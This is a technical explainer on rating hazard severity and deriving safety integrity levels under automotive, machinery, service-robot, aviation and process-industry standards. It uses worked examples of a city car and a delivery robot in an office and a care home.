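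This is a bad crash, but belts, seats and crumple zones protect the people inside, and most would survive. S2 is a reasonable illustrative class, though the calculation doesn't prove it. A real team would look for data on rear-end crashes, as it did for pedestrians. The class also depends on speed. At 20 km/h the same crash changes each car's speed by at most 10 km/h, which suggests S1. On a motorway at 120 km/h the change could reach 60 km/h, which suggests S3.

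| Event | Class |
|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian, impact at 50 km/h | S3 |
| False emergency braking at 50 km/h, car close behind | S2 |
| False emergency braking at 50 km/h, motorcyclist close behind | S3 |
| False emergency braking at 50 km/h, nobody behind, passengers belted | S0 |

A motorcyclist has no bodywork for protection, so false braking with one close behind needs its own row with a higher class.

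### Worst conceivable, worst credible or typical

A severity class depends on which outcome the analyst has in mind. The *worst conceivable* outcome is the most harm that is physically possible. The *typical* outcome is the one that usually follows the event. The *worst credible* outcome lies between them and is the most harm that a reasonable person would expect to see among many such events.

The two-second miss shows how much depends on this choice. It ends in an impact at 20 km/h:

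- **Typical:** an average adult has a 7% chance of a serious injury, so the event is S1.
- **Worst credible:** a 75-year-old has a 17% chance of a serious injury, so the event is S2.
- **Worst conceivable:** someone hits their head on the kerb and dies, so the event is S3.

If a team always rates a failure by its worst conceivable outcome, nearly every failure of a moving car becomes S3, because almost any collision could kill someone and false braking could cause a pile-up with a coach. The classes then no longer separate the failures that need the most evidence from the rest, and the team puts equal effort into all of them.

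Rating hazards by their typical outcome has the opposite effect. Lindland reports that about 70.9% of crashes in the United States cause only property damage, 28.6% injure someone, and 0.5% are fatal. Among the injuries, he puts 92.1% in S1, 6.9% in S2 and 1% in S3. A team that rated "collision" by its most common outcome would choose S0, even though the same figures include all fatal crashes.

Most safety engineers therefore use the worst credible outcome. The weakness of this approach is that deciding what is "credible" requires a judgement of probability, which the severity rating is supposed to leave out. The 10% in the guide values of ISO 26262 at least makes that judgement explicit. The analyst should also say whose injury the 10% refers to, because the speed that gives a 10% risk is quite different for a 75-year-old than for the average pedestrian.

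The analyst also has to choose the situation, and should do so separately from choosing the outcome. Under ISO 26262, a hazard's final integrity level comes from its worst operational situation rather than an average across situations, as Van Eikema Hommes (2016) explains in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, a comparison for the US Department of Transportation. The rarity of a situation affects only the exposure rating, so the case of a motorcyclist close behind stays at S3 even if it seldom occurs.

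For a manufacturer that sells several versions of a vehicle, *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) recommends keeping the situation and the person at risk fixed and rating the version with the greatest potential for harm. If the hazard is failing to detect a pedestrian, this might be the version with the tallest front or the highest speed. The severity class assigned to that version then applies to the others.

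People are bad at judging in advance which events are credible. Koopman and Widen describe a case in which another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but struck the person, stopped, lost track of them, and then pulled over with the person trapped underneath. Its operator tried to present this as unforeseeable. Perhaps nobody would have predicted the whole sequence, but it is easy to imagine a hazardous event in which the car moves off while an injured person is under it, whatever put the person there, and that event would be S3.

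### How far analysts disagree

Van Eikema Hommes writes that severity is usually relatively easy to define from the resulting harm. Experiments with experts are less reassuring.

Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment*, brought together twelve people with experience of automotive safety assessment, eight of them functional-safety specialists who had taken part in ISO 26262 committee discussions. Three groups of four rated two events involving a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h and no steering wheel or pedals: the pod drives into a pedestrian or cyclist, and the pod brakes when it should not. The groups worked in four rounds of 25 minutes. The organisers reshuffled them after the first and third rounds, and handed out rules for rating severity and controllability before the third round.

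In the first round, two groups gave the collision the same severity class and the third chose a class two away. In the second, all three chose S3. In the remaining two rounds, when the groups had the rules, two chose S2 and one chose S3, but a different group chose S3 each time. For unintended braking, all three groups chose S1 in the first round. Two of them agreed with each other in every later round, while the third chose S2, then S3, then S2 again.

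In the second round, all three groups rated the collision's severity S3, but two arrived at ASIL C, the second-highest integrity level, and the third at QM, for which ordinary quality management is enough. They had disagreed about the other inputs, exposure and controllability.

Khastgir and colleagues conclude that rules reduce variation. Their severity results give little support for this conclusion, because the collision ratings were unanimous before the participants had the rules and divided afterwards. Practice alone could also have changed the ratings, since all the participants rated the same two events four times and no comparison group continued without rules. The experiment gives strong evidence that qualified people disagree, but three groups and two events are too few to estimate how much they disagree in general.

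The rules themselves may explain the split. For a pod travelling faster than 16 km/h, they give S2 if the pedestrian moves at less than 2 km/h and S3 if the pedestrian moves faster, so a group that pictured a standing person would choose S2 and a group that pictured a walking person would choose S3. The organisers told the participants not to question the rules but left them free to interpret them. The rules also take no account of age, and they give S0 when a vehicle below 11 km/h hits a nearly stationary pedestrian, which is hard to defend if that person is frail.

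Experts in aviation also disagree about risk. For *Do experts agree when assessing risks?*, Karanikas and Kaspers asked ten accident investigators at a large European airline to rate the worst outcome, the most credible outcome and the level of risk for each of twelve real events. The investigators' agreement was only low to moderate. Because the events had actually happened, unfamiliar technology cannot explain the disagreement. In a separate study, the researchers used software to weight the judgements of fourteen experienced pilots, and could reliably use only four of them as experts.

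Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, observe that safety analysis often relies on people's estimates of how likely events are, and that experts' opinions carry more weight than other people's. Long experience alone evidently doesn't justify that weight. Money can also influence the ratings. Khastgir and colleagues point out that higher integrity levels cost much more to meet, so car companies have an ongoing incentive to prefer lower ones.

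Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- **Written rules.** A table gives the class for each combination of speed, type of collision and person. SAE J2980, a guide from the vehicle engineers' association SAE, has one for severity, although Khastgir and colleagues find its parameters incomplete. They also revised their own rules after the workshop, and warn that any rule open to interpretation will bring the variation back.
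- **A second team.** Another group rates the same hazards independently and looks for hidden assumptions in the first group's work. Khastgir and colleagues see the merit of this but consider it too slow and expensive for the car industry.
- **Training.** Karanikas and Kaspers recommend that organisations train their staff in published methods of expert judgement, and stop treating experience as proof of expertise.

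A second team for every hazard may well be too expensive, but a company could use one just for ratings near the border between two classes, such as the S2 for false braking. It would also help to write down the assumptions behind each class: the impact speed, the victim's age, the gap to the car behind, and the source of the injury data. Two teams that rate a hazard differently can then find which assumption they disagree on, and sometimes settle it with a measurement.

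### Where nuisance failures go

On the car scale, a nuisance failure is S0. ISO 26262 requires no integrity level for an S0 event, so the team does not have to write a safety goal for it, and the later steps of the safety process do not require anyone to test for it or monitor it. The company may still fix the problem for its customers, but as a quality issue. In aviation, classifying a failure as "no effect" has much the same result, but the category is narrower because discomfort or slight extra work already counts as minor.

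The rail scale has no class for events without any injury, but it covers disruption to service. The same analysis therefore includes a signalling fault that stops trains all morning and one that could cause a collision. This is useful because passengers stuck for hours in a hot train may try to climb out onto the track.

In cars, assigning S0 is safe only if the team has considered every situation that matters. If the team analyses false braking only on an empty road, it will label the fault a nuisance and drop it from the safety process, even though the same fault could injure someone in traffic. An event that is S0 on its own, such as one car stopping in a quiet street, can also become dangerous when many happen at once. Koopman and Widen report numerous mass strandings of robotaxis, including one that people attributed to a concert overloading the mobile network. They ask what would happen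 if an earthquake cut communications across a whole city, when stranded cars would block the roads that ambulances need.

A functional-safety study can also exclude a failure because of its cause, even if its severity class is high. In a study of systems that keep a car in its lane, NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, excluded perception failures that did not come from faulty electronics and stated that they needed an additional analysis. Such a study would exclude most failures to detect a pedestrian, even though the harm is S3, so the team has to cover them under ISO 21448.

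Some researchers have added classes for events that injure nobody. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) keeps S0 to S3 and adds two classes, M1 and M2, based on the two basic rules of German traffic law. The first rule requires constant caution and mutual consideration. The second forbids drivers to endanger others, or to obstruct or bother them more than circumstances make unavoidable. A team could use classes like these to record false stops on empty streets and blocked junctions, and to notice if they became frequent, without having to claim that any one of them could injure someone.

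## Service robots: telling a nuisance from an injury

Service robots work among people outside factories, for example carrying parcels, guiding visitors or cleaning floors. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), a press release from the International Federation of Robotics, reports that almost 250,000 professional models were sold in 2025. About 117,500 of them were for transport and logistics, the kind of work the example robot does. Most failures of these robots only delay someone, so the analyst's main job is to find the few that can injure someone.

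### Why most failures are nuisances, and when they are not

The example robot has only 20 J of kinetic energy. With a reaction time of 0.3 s and gentle braking, it stops within 0.8 m, and because it has no passengers, a sudden stop throws nobody forward. Most people can also get out of its way, since someone who sees it coming from 2 m away has two seconds to step aside. An injury therefore happens only if the detector misses a person, that person does not notice the robot or cannot move, and the impact is hard enough to do damage.

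All this holds for a light, slow robot on a flat floor among healthy adults. The table shows what can change it.

| Condition | Example | Why somebody may get hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Frail or small people | Resident with a walking frame; toddler | They may not step away in time or keep their balance |
| Stairs | The 40 kg robot falls down a 3 m flight | It gains about 1,200 J, some 59 times its energy on the level |
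| Blades | A robot mower runs over a foot | The blade cuts at any driving speed |
| Heat | A robot spills soup | The soup scalds someone, or someone slips on it |
| Lifted loads | A 5 kg parcel falls 1.5 m | It lands with 74 J, almost four times the moving robot's energy |
| Public pavements | A robot stops on a dropped kerb | A wheelchair user has to go round it on the road |
| Balancing machines | A humanoid of 70 kg and 1.7 m loses power | It topples with almost 600 J, and its head lands at about 25 km/h |

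The humanoid figures come from modelling the machine as a uniform pole that pivots at its feet. Cutting the power stops the example robot but makes a balancing machine fall, so engineers cannot assume that doing so is safe.

Injuries often happen in ways that are hard to predict from a robot's mass and speed. In South Korea in 2015, a robot vacuum cleaner sucked in the hair of a woman who was sleeping on the floor, and paramedics had to free her. In 2016 a Knightscope K5, a security robot of about 136 kg, knocked down a 16-month-old boy in a Californian shopping centre and ran over his foot, according to his parents. He had no broken bones. The company said the robot had steered away and the boy had run into it. Later that year a robot at a trade fair in Shenzhen drove into a glass stand, and the broken glass cut a visitor. The organisers blamed an operator for pressing the wrong button.

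Nobody can calculate an injury rate from these press reports of single events, because that requires a full count of injuries and of the hours robots worked. Sales figures provide neither. Minor knocks probably go unreported, while the news does cover accidents such as a robot running over a child. There is little experience of any kind with humanoids. According to LiveNews.co.nz, companies sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids (over 140 cm tall) in 2025, and many current applications still need a remote human operator.

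### Reversible and irreversible injury

Machinery engineers commonly use two severity classes from ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine control systems. The standard defines S1 as a slight injury that normally heals, such as bruises or cuts without complications, and S2 as death or a serious injury that normally doesn't heal, such as an amputation. Analysts using the standard are meant to consider the usual consequences of accidents and normal healing when they choose a class.

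The severity labels for machinery look like those for cars but have different meanings. S2 for machinery covers everything from a lost finger to several deaths, whereas S2 for cars excludes injuries that the victim will probably not survive. Machinery also has no S0, so an event that injures nobody, such as the robot delivering a parcel late, gets no class and is left out of the analysis.

Broken bones are hard to classify because most heal but some leave lasting damage. IEC 62061, a related machinery standard, has four grades and gives examples of the injuries in each. Injuries that need first aid or a doctor count as reversible. A broken limb or a lost finger counts as irreversible, as do the injuries in the top grade, which include death and the loss of an eye or an arm. A team that follows this division puts a fracture in S2, even though a young adult's broken wrist usually heals well.

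The class is one of the inputs to the required performance level, the machinery counterpart of a car's ASIL.

### How hard a robot may touch someone

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people, limits the force and pressure of contact for each part of the body. The new edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporates the specification's requirements, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The values below are from the 2016 text, and a team should check them against the new edition before using them.

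| Part of the body | Force while clamped | Force in a brief impact | Pressure while clamped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | None given | 110 N/cm² |
| Chest (breastbone) | 140 N | 280 N | 120 N/cm² |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 140 N/cm² |
| Shin | 130 N | 260 N | 220 N/cm² |

A contact has to stay within both the force limit and the pressure limit. A robot that presses on a shin with 130 N over one square centimetre meets both. If it applies the same force through an edge of half a square centimetre, the pressure is 260 N/cm², which is too high. A designer can therefore reduce the pressure considerably by rounding the corners.

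The specification also gives a simple model for impacts, with two masses and a spring between them:

$$F = v\,\sqrt{k\,\mu}, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R\,m_H}{m_R + m_H}$$

*F* is the peak force, *v* the robot's speed, *k* the stiffness of the body part, $m_R$ the robot's mass, and $m_H$ the person's effective mass at the point of contact. For the shin, the specification uses *k* = 60,000 N/m and $m_H$ = 75 kg. With a hard front, the example robot hits a shin at 1 m/s with about 1,250 N, almost five times the 260 N limit. To stay within the limit, it would have to slow to 0.2 m/s or have a springy bumper that compresses by about 10 cm.

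So a robot that seems harmless can fail the test by a wide margin. The limits roughly mark the point where contact begins to hurt, well below the level that does lasting damage, so exceeding them does not make the knock an S2 injury. The model also overstates the force on a shin, since a real leg swings back and does not have the whole body's mass behind it.

The limits don't formally apply to the example robot. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers industrial robot applications and excludes consumer products, service robots that the public can reach, and hazards that arise when the public or non-working adults have access. A team can still use the figures for comparison if it keeps in mind that the pressure limits come from tests on healthy adult volunteers. A force that only hurts a factory worker may tear an old person's skin. The limits also concern only the point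 of contact, so a gentle push that makes someone fall over can satisfy all of them.

### The standard for service robots

ISO 13482 is the safety standard for robots like the example one. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), the draft of its second edition, covers personal and professional service robots, whether they are stationary, mobile or worn on the body. It excludes several kinds of machine, among them:

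- robots that travel faster than 20 km/h
- toys, and robots that fly or travel on water
- industrial, medical and military robots
- cleaning robots and lawn mowers that have their own IEC standards

The draft gives no requirements for taking part in road traffic or for carrying people, so a pavement robot that crosses streets needs another basis for that part of its safety case. A robot well within the draft's scope can still be dangerous. At 20 km/h, the example robot would have over 600 J of kinetic energy, about 31 times as much as at walking pace.

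Much of the draft concerns the conditions in the table above. Its clauses cover a robot's stability while it travels, while it carries a load and after a collision, and whether people are aware of the robot, since they won't move away from one they haven't noticed. A new clause covers robots that use lifts. For control systems, ISO adopts the approach of ISO 13849 and IEC 62061, in which a designer determines the severity of an injury, its probability and the possibility of avoiding it. A footnote to two of the older standards that the draft relies on, which cover approach speeds and ergonomic design, requires designers to consider whether the figures suit the robot's intended users, "especially for elderly people and children".

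The second edition of ISO 13482 is close to publication. ISO registered the final draft in July 2025, and in mid-2026 the ISO catalogue entry for *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* still placed it in the approval phase, due to replace the 2014 edition. *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, a webinar from the certification company Intertek, already uses the name "EN ISO 13482:2026". This suggests that the industry expects the new edition in 2026, but doesn't prove that ISO has published it.

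Balancing robots will get their own standard, ISO 25785-1, though at first only for industrial use. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, a news report from February 2026, describes the project through an interview with Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3. The committee could not easily agree on what a humanoid is, because designs differ in their arms, legs and wheels, so it defined the group by behaviour. The standard will cover machines that need constant control to stay upright and may fall when they lose power, including two-legged, four-legged and balancing wheeled robots. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part, and they aim to publish it in about May 2028. Until then, a company that puts a humanoid in a shop or a home has to work out the severity of a fall largely for itself.

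### The example robot in two buildings

Suppose a company sells the example robot to an office and to a care home. In each building, the detector misses a person standing in a corridor, and the robot hits their shin at 1 m/s.

In the office, the person is a healthy adult. The push changes their speed by about 0.35 m/s, and they take a step to recover. They have a bruise the next day, so the severity class is S1.

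In the care home, the same push is class S2. The person may be 85 and use a walking frame, and the push can knock them over because they can't take the quick step that saved the office worker from falling. Most hip fractures in old people follow a fall. Many patients never walk as well again after one, and studies typically find that between a fifth and a third die within a year.

S2 is the better choice for the care home because the team should rate the worst credible outcome, which among residents is a broken hip. That injury is often permanent, and ISO 13849-1 offers only two classes. One could argue that the care home is also S1, since the standard bases severity on the usual consequences, and most knocks will not cause a fall and most falls do not break a hip.

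Other failures of the same robot need their own rows.

| Failure | Office | Care home |
|---|---|---|
| Hits a standing person at 1 m/s | S1: bruise | S2: fall, hip fracture |
| Stops for nobody in an empty corridor | No class: late parcel | No class: late parcel |
| Stops for nobody just in front of someone walking | S1: stumble, bruise | S2: fall, hip fracture |
| Stops for nobody in a narrow exit during a fire | S2: smoke, possibly death | S2: smoke, possibly death |

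The S1 ratings depend on who uses the office. If it has a public reception or a crèche, the robot could plausibly hit a frail visitor or a small child, and the collision becomes S2. The team should state its assumption about who uses the building next to the severity class and in the user manual, because moving the robot to a care home changes the class even if the robot itself stays the same.

The manufacturer could also make the care-home robot gentler by lowering its speed to 0.3 m/s and fitting a soft bumper. At that speed, the push changes a 75 kg person's speed by only 0.1 m/s, and the bumper spreads it over a longer time. Some residents would still fall, so the class should stay at S2 until there is evidence that the slower knock does not topple frail people. The lower speed still helps by giving people longer to move away.

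### Failures that people mind although nobody gets hurt

A failure without a severity class can still make people switch the robot off for good. *A Taxonomy of Domestic Robot Failure Outcomes*, by Cameron, Castle-Green and colleagues, reports four workshops in which nine robotics experts and 16 members of the public imagined a robot that loads and unloads the dishwasher. The participants named 44 possible failures and placed each one on a grid of probability and impact. The researchers converted each position into a probability score and an impact score, both from 1 to 5, and multiplied the two to get a risk score of up to 25.

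| Failure | Average score | Workshops that rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Causes emotional harm to users | 25.0 | 1 |
| Costs too much | 23.3 | 3 |
| Is unsafe around children or pets | 15.0 | 3 |
| Is inefficient | 15.0 | 1 |
| Physically harms users | 8.8 | 4 |
| Breaks dishes | 7.3 | 4 |
| Stacks dishes badly | 5.0 | 1 |

Cameron and colleagues call every score of 14 or more "catastrophic", so a high price counts as catastrophic but physical injury to the user does not. The scores combine severity with probability, as a risk priority number does, so they are not severity classes. An extremely unlikely death scores 5, the same as badly stacked dishes. The averages are also fragile, because several come from a single workshop, and the same groups rated specific examples of emotional harm much lower than emotional harm in general.

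The workshops are more useful for finding hazards than for ranking them. Participants thought that harm to a child or a pet would be as bad as harm to an adult user but far more likely, because children might treat the robot as a toy, and one participant's cat likes to climb into the dishwasher. They blamed the user for only one of the 44 failures, in which a mobile phone left beside the machine ends up in the wash. People who overlook their own possible mistakes will not report them, so designers have to look for misuse by other means in the hazard analysis.

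Emotional harm can be more than a nuisance. The draft of ISO 13482 has a clause on mental stress, and a robot that frightens a person with dementia every day could damage their health. For lesser annoyances, Cameron and colleagues classify what people do afterwards. People may keep their distance from the robot, change what they ask it to do, use it only under supervision, stop using it, or refuse to buy from the company again. A company can count these reactions, and some affect safety. For example, a nurse who no longer trusts the robot may push it out of the way by hand or leave it in front of a fire door.

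A robot's response to a problem can be worse than the problem. In *REX*, Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024) showed 162 people online one of six stories in which a household robot could not do what somebody had asked. The robot did nothing in one version, and in three others it tried an alternative (a "repair") and explained itself in increasing detail.

| Robot's response | Action appropriate | Explanation helpful |
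|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.6% | 13.5% |
| Repair, names the type of conflict | 47.5% | 58% |
| Repair, gives the reason for the conflict | 67.9% | 83.3% |
| Repair, gives the reasons for the conflict and the repair | 76.5% | 93.2% |

The online study did not include a repair without an explanation, so its results can't separate the benefit of the repair from the benefit of the explanation. The rise over the last three rows must come from the explanations, since the robot did the same thing in all three.

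Approval depended heavily on the story. In one, the robot could not take the dogs for a walk, so it opened the back door to let them out. A missed walk is a nuisance, but a small child could get out onto the street through the open door. This repair was judged inappropriate in 65% of responses, compared with between 11% and 23% for three stories without such a risk. In a follow-up with a real robot, eight people discussed stories of this kind. Seven considered the risk severe, and five wanted the robot to stop, tell them and wait rather than attempt a repair on its own. These are a small group's opinions about scripted scenes, but they agree with ordinary hazard analysis, in which every fallback action needs its own severity rating.

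### Choosing actions by the impact of a failure

A robot can also plan so that a failure does less damage when it comes. If it carries a bottle of hot water down a corridor, it can hold the bottle on the side away from people. Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Gracefully*, turn this idea into a cost that a motion planner can minimise:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[V(x_t, x_{t-1}) + w\sum_{j}\sum_{i} P_t(x_t, e_i, r_j \mid \text{failure})\; S(e_i, r_j)\Big]$$

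*V* is the cost of moving from one position $x$ to the next. *P* is the probability that, if the robot fails at time *t*, its part $r_j$ harms the person or object $e_i$. The part may be the robot's body, an object it carries, or that object's contents. *S* is the severity of that harm, and *w* sets how much weight safety gets relative to efficiency. The formula leaves out how likely the robot is to fail, because the method assumes that some failures are inevitable.

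The method estimates *P* for a dropped object by drawing a box around it and around each nearby thing, then measuring how much the object's box overlaps each of the others when seen from above. The probability is the overlap as a share of the smaller box, provided that the nearby thing is not above the object.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this in FailBench, their simulator for robot failures. A robot arm carried an object across a table along one of four paths, past things with a severity of 10 or 2. They simulated each path 60 times. In each run, the arm had a 25% chance of dropping the object at a random moment.

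| Path | Movement cost | Predicted impact | Total cost (w = 1) | Observed impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 1.914 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 1.710 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 1.722 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 2.194 | 0.27 |

The method correctly identified path 4 as the safest and path 2 as the most harmful, and its impact predictions for paths 3 and 4 were close. But the observed impact was about ten times the prediction for path 1 and thirteen times for path 2. Path 2 had the lowest total cost, so a planner using the formula with these settings would have chosen the most harmful path. With the observed impacts in place of the predicted ones, path 3 would have had the lowest total cost.

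Each path had only about 15 drops, so chance may explain part of the gap. The overlap estimate probably also contributes to it, because it ignores objects that fly sideways, bounce or roll. The experiment did not include real collapses of a whole arm, which would be even harder to predict.

The severity numbers need as much care as the probabilities. Assigning 10 to a serious harm and 2 to a slight one makes one serious harm exactly as bad as five slight ones. Classes such as S1 and S2 only rank harms, so a team that wants to use the formula has to choose the ratio and defend it. If the ratio is too low, the robot may accept a small chance of scalding a resident to protect several vases.

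Nguyen and colleagues have not yet built the measure into a planner. It also requires data on what each object is and how easily it can be harmed. This is a serious limit for the example robot, because the sum leaves out any person the detector misses, and nothing in it then makes the planner keep the hot soup away from them.

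## From severity class to required integrity level

In cars and machinery, the required integrity level depends on the severity of the harm, how often people are in the dangerous situation, and whether they could avoid the harm. In aircraft, it depends on severity alone.

### Exposure, controllability and the ASIL table

*Exposure* (E) measures how often the vehicle is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. *Controllability* (C) measures how likely the people involved are to avoid the harm after the failure. ISO 26262 gives guide values for both.

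| Class | Exposure: share of operating time | Controllability: share of people who avoid the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very low, no figure | 99% or more |
| 2 | Below 1% | 90% to 99% |
| 3 | 1% to 10% | Below 90% |
| 4 | Above 10% | No such class |

E0 covers situations too unlikely to be credible, and C0 covers events that almost anyone can control. Like S0, either class rules out an ASIL.

To choose an exposure class, the analyst assumes that the detector fails and estimates how often the car is in a situation where the failure would matter. A team that chooses a low class because its detector rarely misses anyone is making a mistake, since it relaxes the requirements based on performance it has yet to prove. For many driving situations, engineers can look up exposure in a catalogue from the German car industry association VDA. Controllability is harder to look up. According to *Deriving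 a representative variant for the functional safety development*, companies may rely on the judgement of experienced testers, together with statistics.

The three ratings lead to an ASIL, or to QM (ordinary quality management). NHTSA reproduces the table from the standard in its lane-keeping study:

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 or E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
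| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) describes a shortcut that adds the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. Of the 36 combinations without a zero class, half are QM and only one is D.

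Adding the class numbers works like adding logarithms. It roughly multiplies the probabilities, because one step of exposure or controllability changes a probability by roughly a factor of ten. Severity has no such natural factor, but the table makes one step of severity worth one step of exposure, so one S3 event counts as about as bad as ten S2 events. Because the classes are added, a potentially fatal failure can end up with a low level, or none, if the situation is rare or people can easily control it.

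The table below gives the ratings for the two failures of the example car. The last row adds the motorcyclist, assuming one rides close behind for less than 1% of the driving time.

| Failure | S | E | C | Sum | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | ASIL D |
| False braking, car behind | 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | ASIL B |
| False braking, motorcyclist close behind | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | ASIL B |

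A city car spends far more than a tenth of its time near people who may cross the road, so the exposure class is E4. Nobody inside can brake, and a pedestrian has little chance of jumping clear of a car at 50 km/h, so the controllability class is C3.

The C2 rating for false braking is less certain. It assumes that at least 90% of following drivers leave enough room or react quickly enough. The driver 10 m behind, whose crash justified the S2 rating, is too close and cannot react in time. A team could define the situation more narrowly, as a car only 10 m behind, and choose C3. If cars follow that closely for less than a tenth of the driving time, exposure falls to E3 and the sum is still 8. In dense traffic, exposure might stay at E4, and the level would rise to ASIL C.

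The city affects the motorcyclist's classification even more. Where scooters routinely surround cars, the motorcyclist row becomes S3, E4 and C3, so false braking requires ASIL D, the same level as a missed pedestrian.

The team then writes a safety goal for each hazard, such as "the car must not brake hard without a reason". Schildbach explains that every requirement inherits the highest ASIL of the goals it serves, and the component that implements the requirement inherits that level too. The detector serves both goals, so its requirements start at ASIL D. Engineers can lower the level of individual parts by *decomposition* if two parts can each meet the requirement alone and are sufficiently independent. Two copies of the same detector would not be independent.

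### The risk graph for machinery

ISO 13849-1 uses a risk graph, a tree with three two-way choices, to find the required performance level (PL), from a (lowest) to e (highest). The first choice is the severity class, S1 or S2. The second is whether people are exposed seldom or briefly (F1), or frequently or for long periods (F2). The third is whether people can avoid the hazard, which Phoenix Contact, a maker of industrial controls, words as "possible under specific conditions" (P1) or "hardly possible" (P2).

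| Severity | Exposure | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | F1 | PL a | PL b |
| S1 | F2 | PL b | PL c |
| S2 | F1 | PL c | PL d |
| S2 | F2 | PL d | PL e |

The example robot shares corridors with people all day, so exposure is F2 in both buildings. In the office, the collision is S1 and a healthy adult can step aside (P1), so the function that stops the robot for people needs PL b. In the care home, the collision is S2, so with the same F2 and P1 the function needs PL d.

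P1 is harder to defend in the care home, where a resident with a walking frame may not be able to step aside. If that is usual, the rating should be P2 and the required level should be PL e. A team that keeps P1 should record what makes avoidance possible, such as a warning sound and corridors wide enough to pass.

Phoenix Contact notes that designers may also reduce the required level by one if the hazardous event is unlikely. This would bring the care-home robot down to PL c. The reduction would need supporting evidence, such as a long accident record from similar machines, but hardly any such evidence exists for service robots.

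DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German accident insurers' association, explains that the graph is in an informative annex, for use when no product standard specifies the level. The robot's designers should therefore first check whether ISO 13482 specifies one. DGUV also reports that the standard's software section contains no specific requirements for artificial intelligence, so a team that arrives at PL d has no specific guidance there on how to apply the required rigour to a learned detector.

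Lundteigen (2026) writes in the university course text *Machine Safety* that a new EU Machinery Regulation, with rules on autonomous machines and the safe use of AI, applies from 20 January 2027. She also explains that designers may use IEC 62061 instead of ISO 13849. The two standards have a similar scope, but IEC 62061 expresses the result as a safety integrity level (SIL).

### Levels for aircraft and industrial plants

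In aviation, each failure condition leads directly to a design assurance level (DAL) and an allowed average probability.

| Failure condition | DAL | Allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) |
| Hazardous | B | 10⁻⁷ |
| Major | C | 10⁻⁵ |
| Minor | D | 10⁻³ |
| No effect | E | No limit |

The letters run in the opposite order from those for cars, so A is the strictest DAL but the least strict ASIL. The two methods also treat probability differently. A car engineer rates exposure and controllability before looking up the level. An aircraft engineer first determines how severe the failure would be, including how well the crew could cope with it, and then has to show that it is rare enough. If the failure would be catastrophic, the engineer must also show that no single fault can cause it.

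For software, the DAL determines what developers have to do. DO-178C, the aviation software standard, lists 71 objectives for level A, 26 for level D and none for level E. They include reviewing requirements and measuring how much of the code the tests exercise, but none specifies a failure rate.

Engineers in industrial plants derive a safety integrity level (SIL) from how much a protection must reduce the risk. Suppose a storage tank would overflow once a year without protection, and the operator can tolerate one overflow in 5,000 years. An automatic shut-off valve may then fail at most once in 5,000 demands, a probability of 0.0002. The valve therefore needs SIL 3, which covers probabilities from 0.0001 to 0.001. Each higher level lowers both limits by a factor of ten.

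### Failure rates and what they count

The standards use dangerous failures per hour for functions in frequent or continuous use, such as a robot's constant watch for people, unlike a tank valve that may have to act only once a year. The table combines the SIL bands with the PL bands from Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)*, a page for users of its controls.

| Dangerous failures per hour | SIL | PL |
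|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | None | a |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | b |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | c |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | d |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 | e |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 4 | None |

A thousand robots that each work ten hours a day run for 3.65 million hours a year. At the upper limit of the failure rate for PL b, they would have about 36 dangerous failures a year, and at the upper limit for PL d, about four.

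For cars, Schildbach gives targets in FIT (failures in time), where 1 FIT is one failure in a billion hours. They are 10 FIT, or 10⁻⁸ per hour, for ASIL D and 100 FIT for ASIL B and C. At the ASIL D limit, a million cars that each drive an hour a day would together violate a safety goal about four times a year. Schildbach does not consider these rates low enough for the public to accept automated vehicles, but he says finished systems usually do far better than their targets.

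The standards set these rates for random hardware failures. Engineers can estimate how often such failures occur because many identical parts wear out or break at a fairly steady rate. The rates do not set a permitted error rate for a model.

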